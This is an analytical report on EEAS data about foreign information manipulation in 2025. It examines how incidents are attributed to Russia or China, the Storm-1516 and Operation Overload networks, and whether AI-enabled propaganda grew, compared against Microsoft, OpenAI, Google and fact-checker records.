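The EEAS also publishes no confidence levels with its attributions. In the 2025 data, it attributed 29% of 540 incidents, or about 157, to Russia. If those attributions were on average 95% certain, about 8 of them would be wrong, and at 70%, about 47 would be. The published percentage would be the same in both cases.

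There is a reasonable case for keeping some of the method confidential, since operators who know exactly which traces give them away can remove them. EU DisinfoLab keeps the working group's technical documentation confidential in this way, including attribution thresholds and the methods for assigning incidents to IMSs. Professionals can request access, but approval isn't automatic. The case for confidentiality is much weaker for confidence levels and for a counting rule. Telling Norland's firm that the analysts look at who published first would reveal little it couldn't guess.

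### A framework that grades the evidence

Other organisations do publish a way of expressing how strong an attribution is. Smith and colleagues test a framework that NATO's centre in Riga and the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats introduced in 2022. It sorts evidence by type and by source:

| Source | Technical evidence | Behavioural evidence | Contextual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
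| Open | Domain ownership, IP addresses, economic ties | Account activity, cross-posting, networks of followers | Content, language, political context, who benefits |
| Proprietary | Data from a platform's internal systems | The same, with fuller platform data | The same, with data on earlier takedowns |
| Classified | Intercepted signals, platform data under a warrant | The same, with intercepted signals and human sources | The same, with classified geopolitical assessments |

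An organisation can use the table to tell others which kinds of evidence it relied on without disclosing the evidence itself. A separate legal and ethical assessment covers matters such as data protection, the risk of a lawsuit and whether naming a culprit would be proportionate. Based on this assessment, the organisation may decide not to attribute at all, for instance to protect a secret source.

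Smith and colleagues say technical evidence is relatively objective but needs support from the other types of evidence for a high-confidence attribution. Behaviour and content are often too generic to identify anyone. In the port affair, the contextual evidence fits both Norland and a rival port in a third country, because both would benefit if the lease collapsed. A payment from Norland's trade ministry for the false newspaper's domain fits only Norland.

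The framework also has one scale for confidence and another for the state's responsibility, which uses terms such as "state-encouraged", "state-shaped" and "state-coordinated". In a case study of a campaign focused on corruption, Smith and colleagues conclude with high confidence that the Russian state's role was between shaping and coordinating it. This is more informative than "attributed to Russia" because it allows for the possibility that the government influenced the campaign without directing every step.

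The case studies all concern Russian operations, and one of the two organisations behind the report belongs to a country at war with Russia. The studies show that analysts can use the framework to organise a case against a likely suspect, but not how often it would lead them to blame the wrong state. Testing that would require cases with a known culprit other than Russia, preferably ones in which Russia looked guilty at first.

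Smith and colleagues expect organisations connected to Russia's influence apparatus to go to court to challenge regulatory decisions and account removals. A platform or regulator that relied on an attribution would then have to defend it, and a label alone would help little. The Falsos Amigos case could be graded using registration and ownership records that are already public. These would support high confidence that a Chinese state-owned company was involved, but only low confidence in any claim about who in Beijing approved the websites.

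## Why were 65% of the 2025 incidents left unattributed?

A chart in the fourth report gives the counts behind the percentages. It seems to show 157 incidents attributed to Russia, 31 to China, 4 to both and 348 unattributed, which add up to 540. The 4 are presumably the "rare occasions" when, according to the EEAS, Russian and Chinese infrastructures worked in unison.

| Attribution | Incidents | Share of all 540 | Share of the 192 attributed |
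|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 157 | 29.1% | 81.8% |
| China | 31 | 5.7% | 16.1% |
| Both | 4 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Unattributed | 348 | 64.4% | – |

The unattributed share would normally round to 64%. The EEAS may have counted the 4 joint incidents as unattributed, which would give 352 of 540, or 65.2%, or it may have adjusted the figure so that the three published percentages add up to 100.

The EEAS attributes 29% of all documented incidents to Russia, or 157 incidents. China Observers' *Europe's Awakening to the FIMI Challenge*, a commentary on the report, misstates this as 29% of "the attributable incidents", which would be about 56. Russia's share of the attributed incidents is about 82%.

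If the attributions are correct, Russia was responsible for at least 29% of the incidents. Adding the joint incidents raises its share to 30%, and adding every unattributed incident would raise it to 94%. The same calculation gives China a range of 6% to 71%. Russia was probably behind most of the 348 unattributed incidents, since Ukraine, France, Moldova and Germany were the most frequent targets, but the EEAS doesn't publish a number.

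### What keeps the operators hidden

The main reason, according to the EEAS, is that the channels in these incidents hide their operators and funding. In the port affair, one payment from Norland's trade ministry ties the false *Harbour Post* to the state. If the marketing firm had paid for the domain in cryptocurrency through a reseller, analysts would still have the article, the audio clip and the forty posts, but no link to Norland. Operators typically acquire cryptocurrency wallets and VPN services, which hide a user's location, before an operation begins.

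A payment record may also lead only to a middleman. The EEAS describes a business it calls "FIMI-as-a-service", in which clients plan and finance manipulation but subcontract the work. Outsourcing lets a government deny involvement, and investigators must also prove who hired the contractor. In 2025, Meta disrupted two campaigns in Africa in which local people worked for hire, likely on behalf of actors based in Russia. Those actors could be a ministry, a company or a wealthy private citizen.

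Contractors can even make it unclear which country is behind an incident. The hired bot network on X boosted both Operation Overload, which is aligned with Russia, and Spamouflage, which is aligned with China. If the same bots promoted a video that analysts had never seen before, the bots' history would fit a Russian client and a Chinese one equally well, and the real client could be someone else. Analysts would have clear evidence that the accounts were coordinated but would not know which state to record, if any.

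Fake accounts are also cheap enough to throw away. In 2025, European police arrested seven people and dismantled a network behind 49 million of them, according to the EEAS. The 10,500 channels in its data for that year equal 0.02% of that number. An account that an operator uses once and abandons has no history for analysts to compare with other activity. But disposable accounts prevent attribution only if every important channel in an incident is equally anonymous. If Russia's foreign ministry starts a story, analysts hardly need to know who owns the fifty accounts that repeat it to attribute the incident.

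Platforms hold data that outside analysts can't see, and most large platforms restrict access to it. X may have the phone numbers, login addresses and payment details behind the twenty accounts in the port affair, while analysts see only the posts. The EEAS argues that sharing its analysis with police, regulators and financial investigators would make attribution stronger. If so, some of the 348 incidents may be unattributed only because other organisations hold the evidence.

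The political risk of naming a state probably explains less. The EEAS publicly attributed 157 incidents to Russia, so attributing one more would add little risk. The risk is greater when an attribution points to a particular intelligence agency, or to a country with which member states want to keep trading. Governments sometimes accept that risk. China Observers reports that in 2025 Germany summoned the Russian ambassador over election interference. The EEAS gives no example of an incident that it left unattributed for political reasons, but it would have little reason to disclose one.

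### Who runs Storm-1516?

The EEAS describes Storm-1516 as "non-attributed" but Russia-aligned. Yet it names John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Russia, among the people the EU has sanctioned for FIMI activities. It says several of the sanctioned actors have direct links to the cases in its chapter on operations, which includes Storm-1516.

Dougan's role is the best established. In its investigation of Storm-1516, France's agency VIGINUM names him together with members of the circles around Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group, and the nationalist ideologue Aleksandr Dugin. The full French version, from VIGINUM's parent secretariat, the SGDSN, uses the word "avérée" (proven) in its heading on Dougan's involvement through the CopyCop network of websites, but only "proximité" (closeness) in its heading on Prigozhin's network.

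Several sources place a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), above Dougan. The US Treasury sanctioned CGE for directing and subsidising deepfakes and other disinformation about candidates in the 2024 American election, according to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026). VIGINUM concluded that the sanctions could indicate that CGE may be responsible for creating and spreading Storm-1516's content.

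The Washington Post found more direct evidence in over 150 documents. According to gnidaproject's *John Dougan's "Cuban" connection to Valery Korovin and CGE*, the documents indicate that CGE's director, Valery Korovin, directed and subsidised Dougan. They also show payments from Yury Khoroshenky, a liaison from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The investigators at gnidaproject had been sceptical of CGE's involvement until they read the Post's article.

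Khoroshenky is the most important person for attributing Storm-1516 to the Russian state. VIGINUM calls him a "potential officer" of the GRU's Unit 29155 and notes that others have publicly accused him of financing and coordinating the group. Ukrainian intelligence says that Unit 29155 paid for the group's servers and AI tools and that Khoroshenky coordinates the operation, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Western officials also told Bloomberg they believed the GRU backed the operation.

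DFRLab reports that Microsoft considers Storm-1516 a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, Prigozhin's former troll factory. The Foundation to Battle Injustice, another organisation linked to Prigozhin, may produce some of Storm-1516's content. The EEAS found that Storm-1516 and the foundation attack many of the same leaders, and that Storm-1516's paid influencers consistently promote the foundation's material.

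These accounts are compatible. A GRU officer could provide the money, CGE the instructions, Dougan the websites and the foundation some of the stories. But the accounts share sources, so counting each one separately would exaggerate the evidence. VIGINUM's remark about CGE relies on the American sanctions, and DFRLab's overview relies on VIGINUM, Microsoft and the Treasury. Malpedia's *Storm-1516*, an entry in an online catalogue of cyber threats, also names CGE and the GRU as supporters, but its figure of over 300 websites matches Recorded Future's, so it is probably not an independent finding. Ukrainian intelligence may have its own sources, but Ukraine is at war with Russia and outsiders can't examine the evidence.

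Storm-1516 can remain "non-attributed" even though the Council sanctioned Dougan, because the sanctions required establishing only what he did, while attribution requires establishing who controls the whole operation. Dougan could be an employee, a contractor or a subsidised volunteer, so his involvement doesn't by itself make the Russian state responsible.

The label is harder to defend if the documents are genuine. All the sources link Storm-1516 to Russia and differ mainly about which organisation does what, and the category "attributed to Russia" doesn't require naming a particular agency. Payments from a GRU officer would be the kind of hidden connection that makes a channel state-linked under the Exposure Matrix. The EEAS may not accept the documents, or it may require evidence that its own analysts can check. In its account of its 2025 activities, the EEAS says it agreed with VIGINUM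 to adopt the IMS framework, partly to allow "clearer attribution thresholds". It doesn't say what the thresholds are, so outsiders can't tell how far Storm-1516 falls short of them.

The fourth report is also inconsistent about attribution. In its pages on Armenia, the EEAS analyses "Russian FIMI campaigns", names Storm-1516 and Operation Overload as their main drivers, and predicts what "Russian IMS" will do next. A reader of those pages would conclude that Russia runs both operations, but the report appears to leave them unattributed in its count of incidents.

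### Operation Overload

Analysts know a good deal about how Overload, also known as Matryoshka, works. One set of fake accounts on X and Bluesky, the "seeders", publishes a video that imitates a news outlet or another organisation, and a second set, the "amplifiers", reposts it. The EEAS found that known accounts provide almost all of this amplification. Overload uses X for Western European languages and Telegram for Eastern European ones, and it responds to some breaking news within 24 to 48 hours.

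All this is strong evidence that somebody coordinates the accounts. But a private firm, an intelligence service or a well-funded group of enthusiasts could use seeders and amplifiers. The two 2024 investigations that the EEAS cites on Overload, by VIGINUM and CheckFirst, call it "pro-Russian" in their titles, which describes its sympathies without identifying who runs it. The fourth report names the companies that run Doppelgänger but names no operator for Overload. "Non-attributed" therefore fits Overload better than it fits Storm-1516.

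How analysts divide Overload's output into incidents could greatly affect the overall percentages. The operation produced more than 700 videos in 2025, which exceeds the total of 540 incidents, so the EEAS must have grouped many of them together or left them out. Counting one incident for every ten videos would give about 70 incidents, while counting one for every two would give about 350, slightly more than the whole unattributed category.

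The EEAS doesn't publish the number of incidents for either operation. If the two together accounted for 150 of the 348, attributing them to Russia would raise its share from 29% to 57% and reduce the unattributed share to 37%, without any change in the operations themselves.

### Do shared incidents show coordination?

The EEAS writes that the unattributed incidents "present indicators of coordination with FIMI assets linked to Russian or Chinese attributed infrastructures". This is weaker than it may sound, because an unknown account coordinates with a second account, which is linked to a third that analysts have attributed to a state. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service shortened this to possible coordination with "russian or Chinese entities". Adding "possible" was sensible, but the shorter version leaves out the second account.

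The EEAS doesn't list the indicators or say how many incidents showed each one. The best available evidence is its network graph of about 3,000 channels. A line connects two channels that appeared in the same incident, and a larger dot marks a channel that took part in more incidents. The EEAS interprets the graph's dense core, where TASS, RT, Sputnik and RIA Novosti are among the largest dots, as a sign of "frequent coordination".

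Density is a poor measure of this because large incidents create a disproportionate number of lines. If every channel in an incident connects to every other, *n* channels produce *n*(*n* − 1)/2 lines. The 22 channels in the port affair would produce 231 lines, and an incident with 100 channels would produce 4,950, about 21 times as many. A few large incidents can fill a graph with connections between channels that appeared together in only one incident.

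Channels that take part in many incidents also overlap with unrelated channels by chance. Suppose Norland's state broadcaster takes part in 100 of 540 incidents, and an unrelated channel appears in five incidents picked at random. The chance that they share at least one incident is about 64%, but the chance that they share all five is only about 1 in 5,000. One shared incident is therefore almost no evidence of a connection, though many shared incidents are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

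The EEAS bases its argument on repetition. It describes state-aligned accounts that "consistently" appear alongside known Russian channels, which rules out chance as a general explanation but doesn't rule out copying. For example, a retired man who chooses to share a state broadcaster's stories every morning would also consistently appear alongside it.

The graph connects Paperwall, a network aligned with China, to aif.ru, the website of the Russian newspaper *Argumenty i Fakty*, because Paperwall fills many of its sites with text copied and translated from Russian sources. The newspaper needn't know that Paperwall exists. The graph also connects Overload to Spamouflage because both hired bots from the same supplier, but this doesn't mean that they work together.

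The EEAS considers cross-posting between the Russian and Chinese ecosystems "largely opportunistic". That seems right, and it means that two channels can repeatedly promote the same material without coordinating. By the same standard, an anonymous Telegram channel that often appears in the same incidents as TASS shouldn't be assumed to coordinate with Moscow without further evidence.

There are good reasons to suspect more than copying in many cases. Storm-1516 began to target Armenia in April 2025, 14 months before the country's election, when few independent enthusiasts would have been thinking about it. It then shifted towards Moldova, peaking in September, the month of the vote there. Overload had concentrated on Moldova since April. After the vote, both turned mainly to Armenia. The early start and the parallel shift look more like planning, although two separate groups could have followed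 the same election calendar.

Past cases also support the suspicion. Investigators have traced Doppelgänger and Portal Kombat to companies that the EU later sanctioned. In both cases, it would have been correct to guess, before the companies were named, that a well-resourced pro-Kremlin operation had organised backing from Russia. These cases are a reasonable basis for judging large operations like Overload, but a much weaker one for judging a single anonymous account with a few hundred followers.

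Timing and access can show whether channels are coordinating or just copying each other. If an anonymous channel posts the forged letter from Selmark's port authority ten minutes before Norland's broadcaster does, it didn't get the letter from the broadcast. If twenty accounts promote the same obscure posts in the same order, they are probably working from a list, as the EEAS suspects the hired bots do. It would help to know how many of the 348 incidents have evidence this strong.

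### The risk of circularity

The EEAS said in its second report that its data reflected patterns in "known outlets" or in independently attributed operations by selected actors. An incident unconnected to those outlets or operations had little chance of entering the sample. Most of the recorded incidents were therefore likely to have some connection to Russian or Chinese channels, whoever was behind them.

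Suppose, as an extreme example, that Selmark's analysts opened a case only when at least one of the channels had appeared with a Norland channel before. Every unattributed incident in their data would then show a link to Norland, including those that the retired man started on his own. It would be true that all the unattributed incidents had links to Norland, but this would only restate the rule for opening a case.

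The links can also become more indirect over time. Channel A appears in an incident with Norland's broadcaster, so the analysts add it to their list. They then find channel B through A, and C through B. C may never have shared an incident with anything Norland owns. If the analysts count each new channel as another Norland-aligned asset, the network will seem to grow even if Norland does nothing.

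The EEAS doesn't necessarily work this way. Its analysts may require several kinds of evidence at each step, and under the Exposure Matrix a channel counts as state-aligned only if its alignment is systematic. Still, analysts could usefully check how often the same channels appear together in a sample of uncontroversial stories, such as football results or earthquakes. If an anonymous channel overlaps with TASS as often on football as on forged documents, it probably just follows TASS. Coordination becomes more likely if they overlap only on the forgeries.

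The 65% is a share of incidents, so it should not be compared directly with either of the EEAS's conflicting figures for the share of channels left unattributed, 86% and 91%. A few attributed channels can be enough to attribute an incident that also involves dozens of anonymous ones, so the share of unattributed incidents can easily be much lower than the share of unattributed channels.

### Why the first sample had no unattributed incidents

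In its pilot study of late 2022, the EEAS found Russian actors in 88 incidents and Chinese actors in 17, with both in 5. Each of the 100 incidents (88 + 17 − 5) therefore involved at least one of the two, and none was left unattributed, compared with 64% in 2025.

The choice of cases could explain nearly all of this change, since the pilot only included cases in which attributed channels played a significant role. The second report's description of its data suggests a similar restriction, and its main findings don't give a breakdown by state. For the third edition, the best comparison is with channels, and the EEAS notes that unattributed ones predominated in that year's graph too.

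A rough test is to apply the pilot's rule to the 2025 data by removing the 348 unattributed incidents. Russia took part in 161 of the remaining 192 incidents (84%) and China in 35 (18%), compared with 88% and 17% in the pilot. The pilot had only 100 incidents, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The attributed incidents look much as they did three years earlier, as one would expect if the EEAS had mainly added a new type of case.

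The pace of recording also fits this explanation. Analysts recorded about 1.5 incidents a day in both the pilot and 2025. All the pilot incidents were connected to an attributed channel, but in 2025 analysts attributed only about one incident every two days. If the team's capacity stayed roughly the same, it must have moved much of its effort to covert networks. The EEAS says it has concentrated on monitoring such infrastructures "in the past years".

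The rise in the unattributed share doesn't show that FIMI operations are becoming "increasingly covert", as the EEAS concludes, because the share would have risen anyway once the analysts began to count incidents without a known state channel. Operations may well be becoming more covert, since Storm-1516 and Overload both expanded in 2025 and sanctions on Russian state media give operators a reason to hide.

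### How many AI-enabled incidents belong to Russia or China?

In the fourth report, the EEAS states that Russian and Chinese actors "have fully embedded AI tools into their FIMI operations". It gives the figure of 147 AI-enabled incidents in the same passage, so readers could easily assume that Russia and China account for all of them. The report doesn't divide the 147 by state, and the published totals do almost nothing to narrow down the answer:

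| Attribution | All incidents | Fewest possible with AI | Most possible with AI | If AI use were evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 157 | 0 | 147 | 43 |
| China | 31 | 0 | 31 | 8 |
| Both | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Unattributed | 348 | 0 | 147 | 95 |

The AI-enabled incidents could all be Russian or all be unattributed. The last column shows the result if 27% of the incidents in each category were AI-enabled, but AI use is unlikely to be spread so evenly. A foreign ministry that publishes a false statement under its own name has less need for a cloned voice than an anonymous network that constantly produces videos.

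The unattributed incidents could well contain more than 95 of the 147, judging also by the examples of AI use. Several of these come from Storm-1516, Overload and Spamouflage. The EEAS describes all three as aligned with a state, and it explicitly calls the first two non-attributed. RRN and Falsos Amigos are among the exceptions, because investigators have traced their websites to particular companies.

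These actors don't use AI in every operation, or at least not in a way that analysts can detect. Even if all 147 AI-enabled incidents were among the 192 attributed ones, 45 attributed incidents would have no recorded AI use. "Fully embedded" is more defensible as a description of several large operations that use AI routinely. The evidence for that comes from fairly detailed case studies, not from the count.

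The EEAS also uses a looser standard of attribution for its claim about AI than for its incident totals. It treats Storm-1516's cloned voices as an example of Russian AI use, but records the operation's incidents as unattributed. Even if Ukrainian intelligence is right that a Russian state agency, GRU Unit 29155, paid for the AI tools, a table of AI-enabled incidents by state would not count these incidents as Russian under the current labels.

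## Do other records confirm the rise in AI use?

Some of the rise from 41 to 147 AI-enabled incidents may come from changes in how the EEAS's analysts detected and coded AI use. One check is to compare the EEAS's counts with data that other organisations collect themselves. Microsoft recorded a steep rise over roughly the same period, but OpenAI's totals show little sign of one. Most other monitors either publish no comparable figure or work too closely with the EEAS to serve as a check.

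### Microsoft's count of AI content

In its annual Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2025) charts the number of "assessed AI content samples" from groups working for hostile states, by date of posting, from January 2023 to July 2025. Microsoft says the use of AI in influence operations had "picked up aggressively" in the last six months.

The chart has no table of numbers, and journalists read it differently. The news agency AP (2025) reported more than 200 instances in July 2025, "more than double" the number in July 2024. *Microsoft* (Zhou, 2025), an article for California Insider, also gave more than 200 but called it more than four times the July 2024 number. Both can be true, but a reporter who saw a fourfold rise would be unlikely to describe it as a doubling.

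The axis labels also don't show whether each point is one month's samples or a running total. Both journalists assumed a monthly count. The table shows how much the difference matters, using round numbers that fit their reports: 20 samples for July 2023, 200 for July 2025, and either 100 (AP) or 50 (Zhou) for July 2024.

| If the chart shows | Growth with AP's reading | Growth with Zhou's reading |
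|---|---|---|
| Monthly counts (July 2025 against July 2024) | 2 times | 4 times |
| A running total (samples added in the year to July 2025 against the year before) | 1.25 times (100 against 80) | 5 times (150 against 30) |

The EEAS's count grew about threefold a year, which is in the middle of this range. This supports a rise in AI use but is weak evidence of its size, because almost any substantial growth would fall within the range.

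Microsoft's chart is most useful for ruling out the explanation that the rise came from the EEAS counting more kinds of AI use in 2025, since that would have raised the EEAS total but not Microsoft's. Better detection is harder to rule out, because it could have raised both totals. Microsoft sorts samples by posting date, which helps a little, because a synthetic video posted in 2024 and found a year later still counts for 2024. But many older posts will have disappeared before anyone looks for them, which makes the recent months look busier.

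Microsoft doesn't explain how it finds the samples or what counts as one. It says it processes more than 100 trillion security signals a day, but these come from sources such as devices, cloud services and login systems, and wouldn't normally show who made a video on X. Microsoft compares China, Iran and Russia, so an increase in Iranian content could raise its total without affecting the EEAS total, which concentrates on Russia and China.

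Microsoft (2026) has since published an edition covering July 2025 to June 2026. In the online summary, Microsoft warns that synthetic content "erodes confidence in digital communications" but gives no new count of AI content from influence operations.

### What AI companies can see

The EEAS sees content after publication. A company that runs a chatbot can see an earlier stage, such as a user asking for twenty angry comments in Polish, even if nobody posts them. The company also has stronger evidence of AI use than any outside analyst, because it doesn't have to guess whether a language model wrote the text.

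In October 2024, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of that year. A year later, in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it put the total since February 2024 at more than 40. This is roughly 20 in the first nine months and 20 in the next twelve, so the pace seems to have held steady or slowed slightly.

This comparison is the hardest to reconcile with a tripling of AI use, but it isn't strong evidence against a rise. The totals include scams and hacking as well as influence operations, and "more than" makes them inexact. OpenAI also chooses which networks to report, and a network that makes ten times as much content as the year before still counts once. Operators who lose their accounts can move to another company's model, or run a downloaded one on their own computers, where no AI company can watch them. OpenAI's count could then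 fall while the EEAS found more AI content.

Google's data also give a different picture of who uses AI. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) reported that Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of all use of Google's Gemini chatbot by influence operators. Russian and Chinese operators may prefer other models, so this doesn't show that Iran produces the most AI propaganda. But it does show that the ranking of states depends heavily on whose records are used.

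### Records that share sources with the EEAS

In its *Threat Landscape* of September 2026, which covers 2025, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), observes that AI continued to spread in malicious activity, including among Information Manipulation Sets. Its summary gives no number for this. The percentages in the summary are for cyber incidents, over half of them attacks that flood a website with traffic until it stops working, so ENISA and the EEAS use "incident" to mean different things.

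The two organisations also work together. ENISA thanks the EEAS's strategic communications team in its acknowledgements, and the EEAS shares the term "Information Manipulation Set" with VIGINUM. The EEAS says it also contributed to ENISA's previous edition, "ensuring the inclusion of FIMI as a key threat". Any agreement between ENISA's FIMI chapter and the EEAS may therefore come partly from the EEAS's own material.

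VIGINUM's investigations are more detailed, but they aren't fully independent of the EEAS's work either. In 2025, the two services and the British foreign office published a joint technical report on African Initiative, a Russian news agency that operates in Africa. VIGINUM's investigations can still provide good evidence that a particular operation uses AI, but they can't show how quickly AI use grew overall, because an agency that investigates a few operations in depth will naturally pick the interesting ones.

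Fact-checkers look at claims that are already circulating, whoever made them. *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026), a monthly report by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO)'s network of fact-checkers, lists the five false stories that circulated most widely in Europe. Two involved AI-generated content. One was about floods in Nepal and Tibet, and the other used a mixture of misleading and AI-generated material that claimed to show Ukrainians being taken to the front by force.

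Two out of five is 40%, well above the EEAS's 27%, but the comparison is close to meaningless. EDMO picked the most widespread stories, and even a random sample of five would give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85%. EDMO also doesn't attribute either AI story to a state. The list does show that stories containing AI-generated content can reach a large audience, which the EEAS's incident count can't show.

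### Why the totals can't be added or ranked

| Record | What it counts | Period | Number | States named | What the organisation sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEAS | Incidents with AI-related TTPs | 2025 | 147 | Russia and China, but no breakdown | Published content |
| Microsoft | AI content samples | July 2025 | Over 200, according to AP | China, Iran, Russia | Published content, by an undisclosed method |
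| OpenAI | Disrupted networks of all kinds | February 2024 to October 2025 | Over 40 | Several, including Russia and China | Use of its own models |
| Google | Influence operators' use of Gemini | Reported in January 2025 | Three quarters Iranian | Iran, China, Russia | Use of its own models |
| EDMO | Most widespread false stories | September 2026 | 2 of 5 with AI content | None for the two stories | Claims that fact-checkers examined |

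Adding such numbers together would count the same operation more than once, as the port affair shows. Suppose Norland's marketing firm used ChatGPT to write the article about the minister's bribe and another company's tool to clone the voice. The EEAS would count one incident. Microsoft might count two samples, the article and the audio clip. OpenAI would count one network if it caught the firm, and X could report removing twenty accounts. The total for this one operation would be 24.

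The numbers can't be meaningfully ranked either, because these organisations count different things. Around the Moldovan election, TikTok acted against 13,000 accounts that may have posted AI-generated comments, more than the 10,500 channels in the EEAS's data for the whole of 2025. Portal Kombat's roughly 10,000 articles a day come to about 3.65 million a year, or 85 times the number of observables the EEAS recorded from all sources. These comparisons don't show that TikTok faced a bigger threat than the EU, or that the EEAS missed 99% of the problem.

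Trends are easier to compare than totals, as long as each organisation keeps its method constant. The EEAS and Microsoft both recorded a clear increase, and ENISA's description is consistent with one. OpenAI's figures are compatible with an increase but don't show one. AI use in influence operations therefore probably grew between 2024 and 2025, but it is unclear whether it grew by half or by a factor of four.

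### What changes when a propaganda site adopts AI

Counts of AI use don't show what operators gain from it. The best evidence on this comes from a single website. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025) examined DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The site mostly republished other outlets' articles with few changes until September 2023, when it began using one of OpenAI's language models to rewrite them.

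The researchers compared the site's articles from before and after its switch to AI. After the switch, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment using articles from both periods, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

AI didn't make the articles measurably more persuasive. But a site still benefits if it can produce more articles that are just as persuasive, particularly if the alternative was to hire writers. Rewriting an article also makes it harder to notice that it came from somewhere else, as with the CGTN articles on the Falsos Amigos websites.

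The study compares one site before and after a change, so it can't rule out that the site's operators also got more money or new instructions at the same time. The model was an early one by current standards. The most important limit is that researchers showed the articles to the survey participants. On the open web, a propaganda site has to find its own readers, and publishing more articles doesn't guarantee that anyone will see them.

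### More content doesn't mean more influence

In its fourth report, the EEAS writes that much of the AI-generated material in 2025 was of low quality and that organic engagement, meaning reactions from real users rather than fake accounts, remained low. It says the operators' objective is "not precision but presence". Microsoft similarly describes groups that rely mainly on AI as moving "from spectacle to saturation".

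The EEAS's case studies give some idea of how little attention this can attract:

- Spamouflage shared at least 50 AI-generated cartoons that showed the EU as subordinate to the United States. Its accounts engage almost exclusively with one another.
- Facebook accounts affiliated with Falsos Amigos have thousands of followers, but individual posts get little or no interaction.
- RRN and its sister sites published about 15 articles a week, many of them AI-generated. On very rare occasions, they got a slight response from real users, but most of their engagement was fake.

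If the audience doesn't grow, publishing more stories means fewer readers for each one. Suppose Norland's firm used to publish 10 stories a month with 1,000 real readers each. With AI, it publishes 36, but each gets 280 readers. Its output is 3.6 times as high, but it still reaches about 10,000 readers.

Storm-1516 is the only IMS that the EEAS credits with organic engagement, but the EEAS also cites its AI videos as examples of content with little impact. Both statements can be true if only a few of Storm-1516's stories succeed, and those succeed for reasons other than the quality of the AI.

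The way Storm-1516 distributes its content supports this explanation. It increasingly relies on contracted influencers, and it places stories on legitimate media platforms as well as on its own sites. In 2025, it created five networks totaling 453 websites. AI probably makes it much cheaper to fill that many sites with articles, but it doesn't supply the real followers that the influencers already have.

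Volume doesn't explain Storm-1516's success either. The EEAS charts the monthly output of Storm-1516 and Operation Overload, using a scale that goes up to 16 items for Storm-1516 and 140 for Overload. Storm-1516 gets real engagement and Overload doesn't, even though Storm-1516 produces far less of the content in these charts.

The EEAS gives an "average" of 5,000 to 4 million views for Storm-1516's content. An average is a single number, so the EEAS presumably means that most items fall in that range. Views are also easy to inflate. The EEAS found that fake accounts pushed up Doppelgänger's view counts without any authentic engagement, and it doesn't say how many of Storm-1516's views came from real people. Even a real view shows only that the content appeared on somebody's screen, not that the person believed it.

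Microsoft tries to measure more than volume by giving AI content an impact score based on what is at stake, how far the content spreads and how long it stays online. But this score mixes potential harm with actual reach, so a clip on a very serious subject might score high even if few people saw it. Microsoft also writes that combining AI with hacking techniques has made operations "more effective". That may be true, but Microsoft doesn't publish evidence that these operations changed more people's opinions.

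However, an operation can succeed even with low engagement. Portal Kombat's articles can influence a chatbot's answers even if no human reads them on the site. Spamouflage made an AI-assisted video in which a Chinese dissident seemed to accuse the Spanish government and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders of corruption. Its accounts typically post such videos as replies to government bodies and other organisations. A handful of viewers is enough if the aim is to damage the dissident's reputation with a few officials, or just to frighten the dissident.

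The published data also can't show whether AI helps or hurts engagement. To find out, the EEAS would have to compare the 147 AI-enabled incidents with the other 393, preferably within the same operation. Storm-1516 would be a good first case because it uses both AI-generated videos and footage staged with real people. If the staged videos regularly got more engagement, the growth in AI use would look more like cost-cutting than a new source of influence.

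### Figures for 2026

The EEAS's most recent publication on the subject, its activity report of June 2026, covers 2025. In it, the EEAS describes AI-generated media in campaigns in the Middle East and North Africa, and says that AI content and paid influencers helped glorify Burkina Faso's military leader, Ibrahim Traoré. The report gives no incident totals for 2026 and no new count of AI-enabled incidents. The last two threat reports came out in March, so the figures for 2026 will probably appear in spring 2027. In the fourth threat report, the EEAS predicts that Russia will continue to rely on AI-enabled content, but doesn't forecast how many incidents will involve it.
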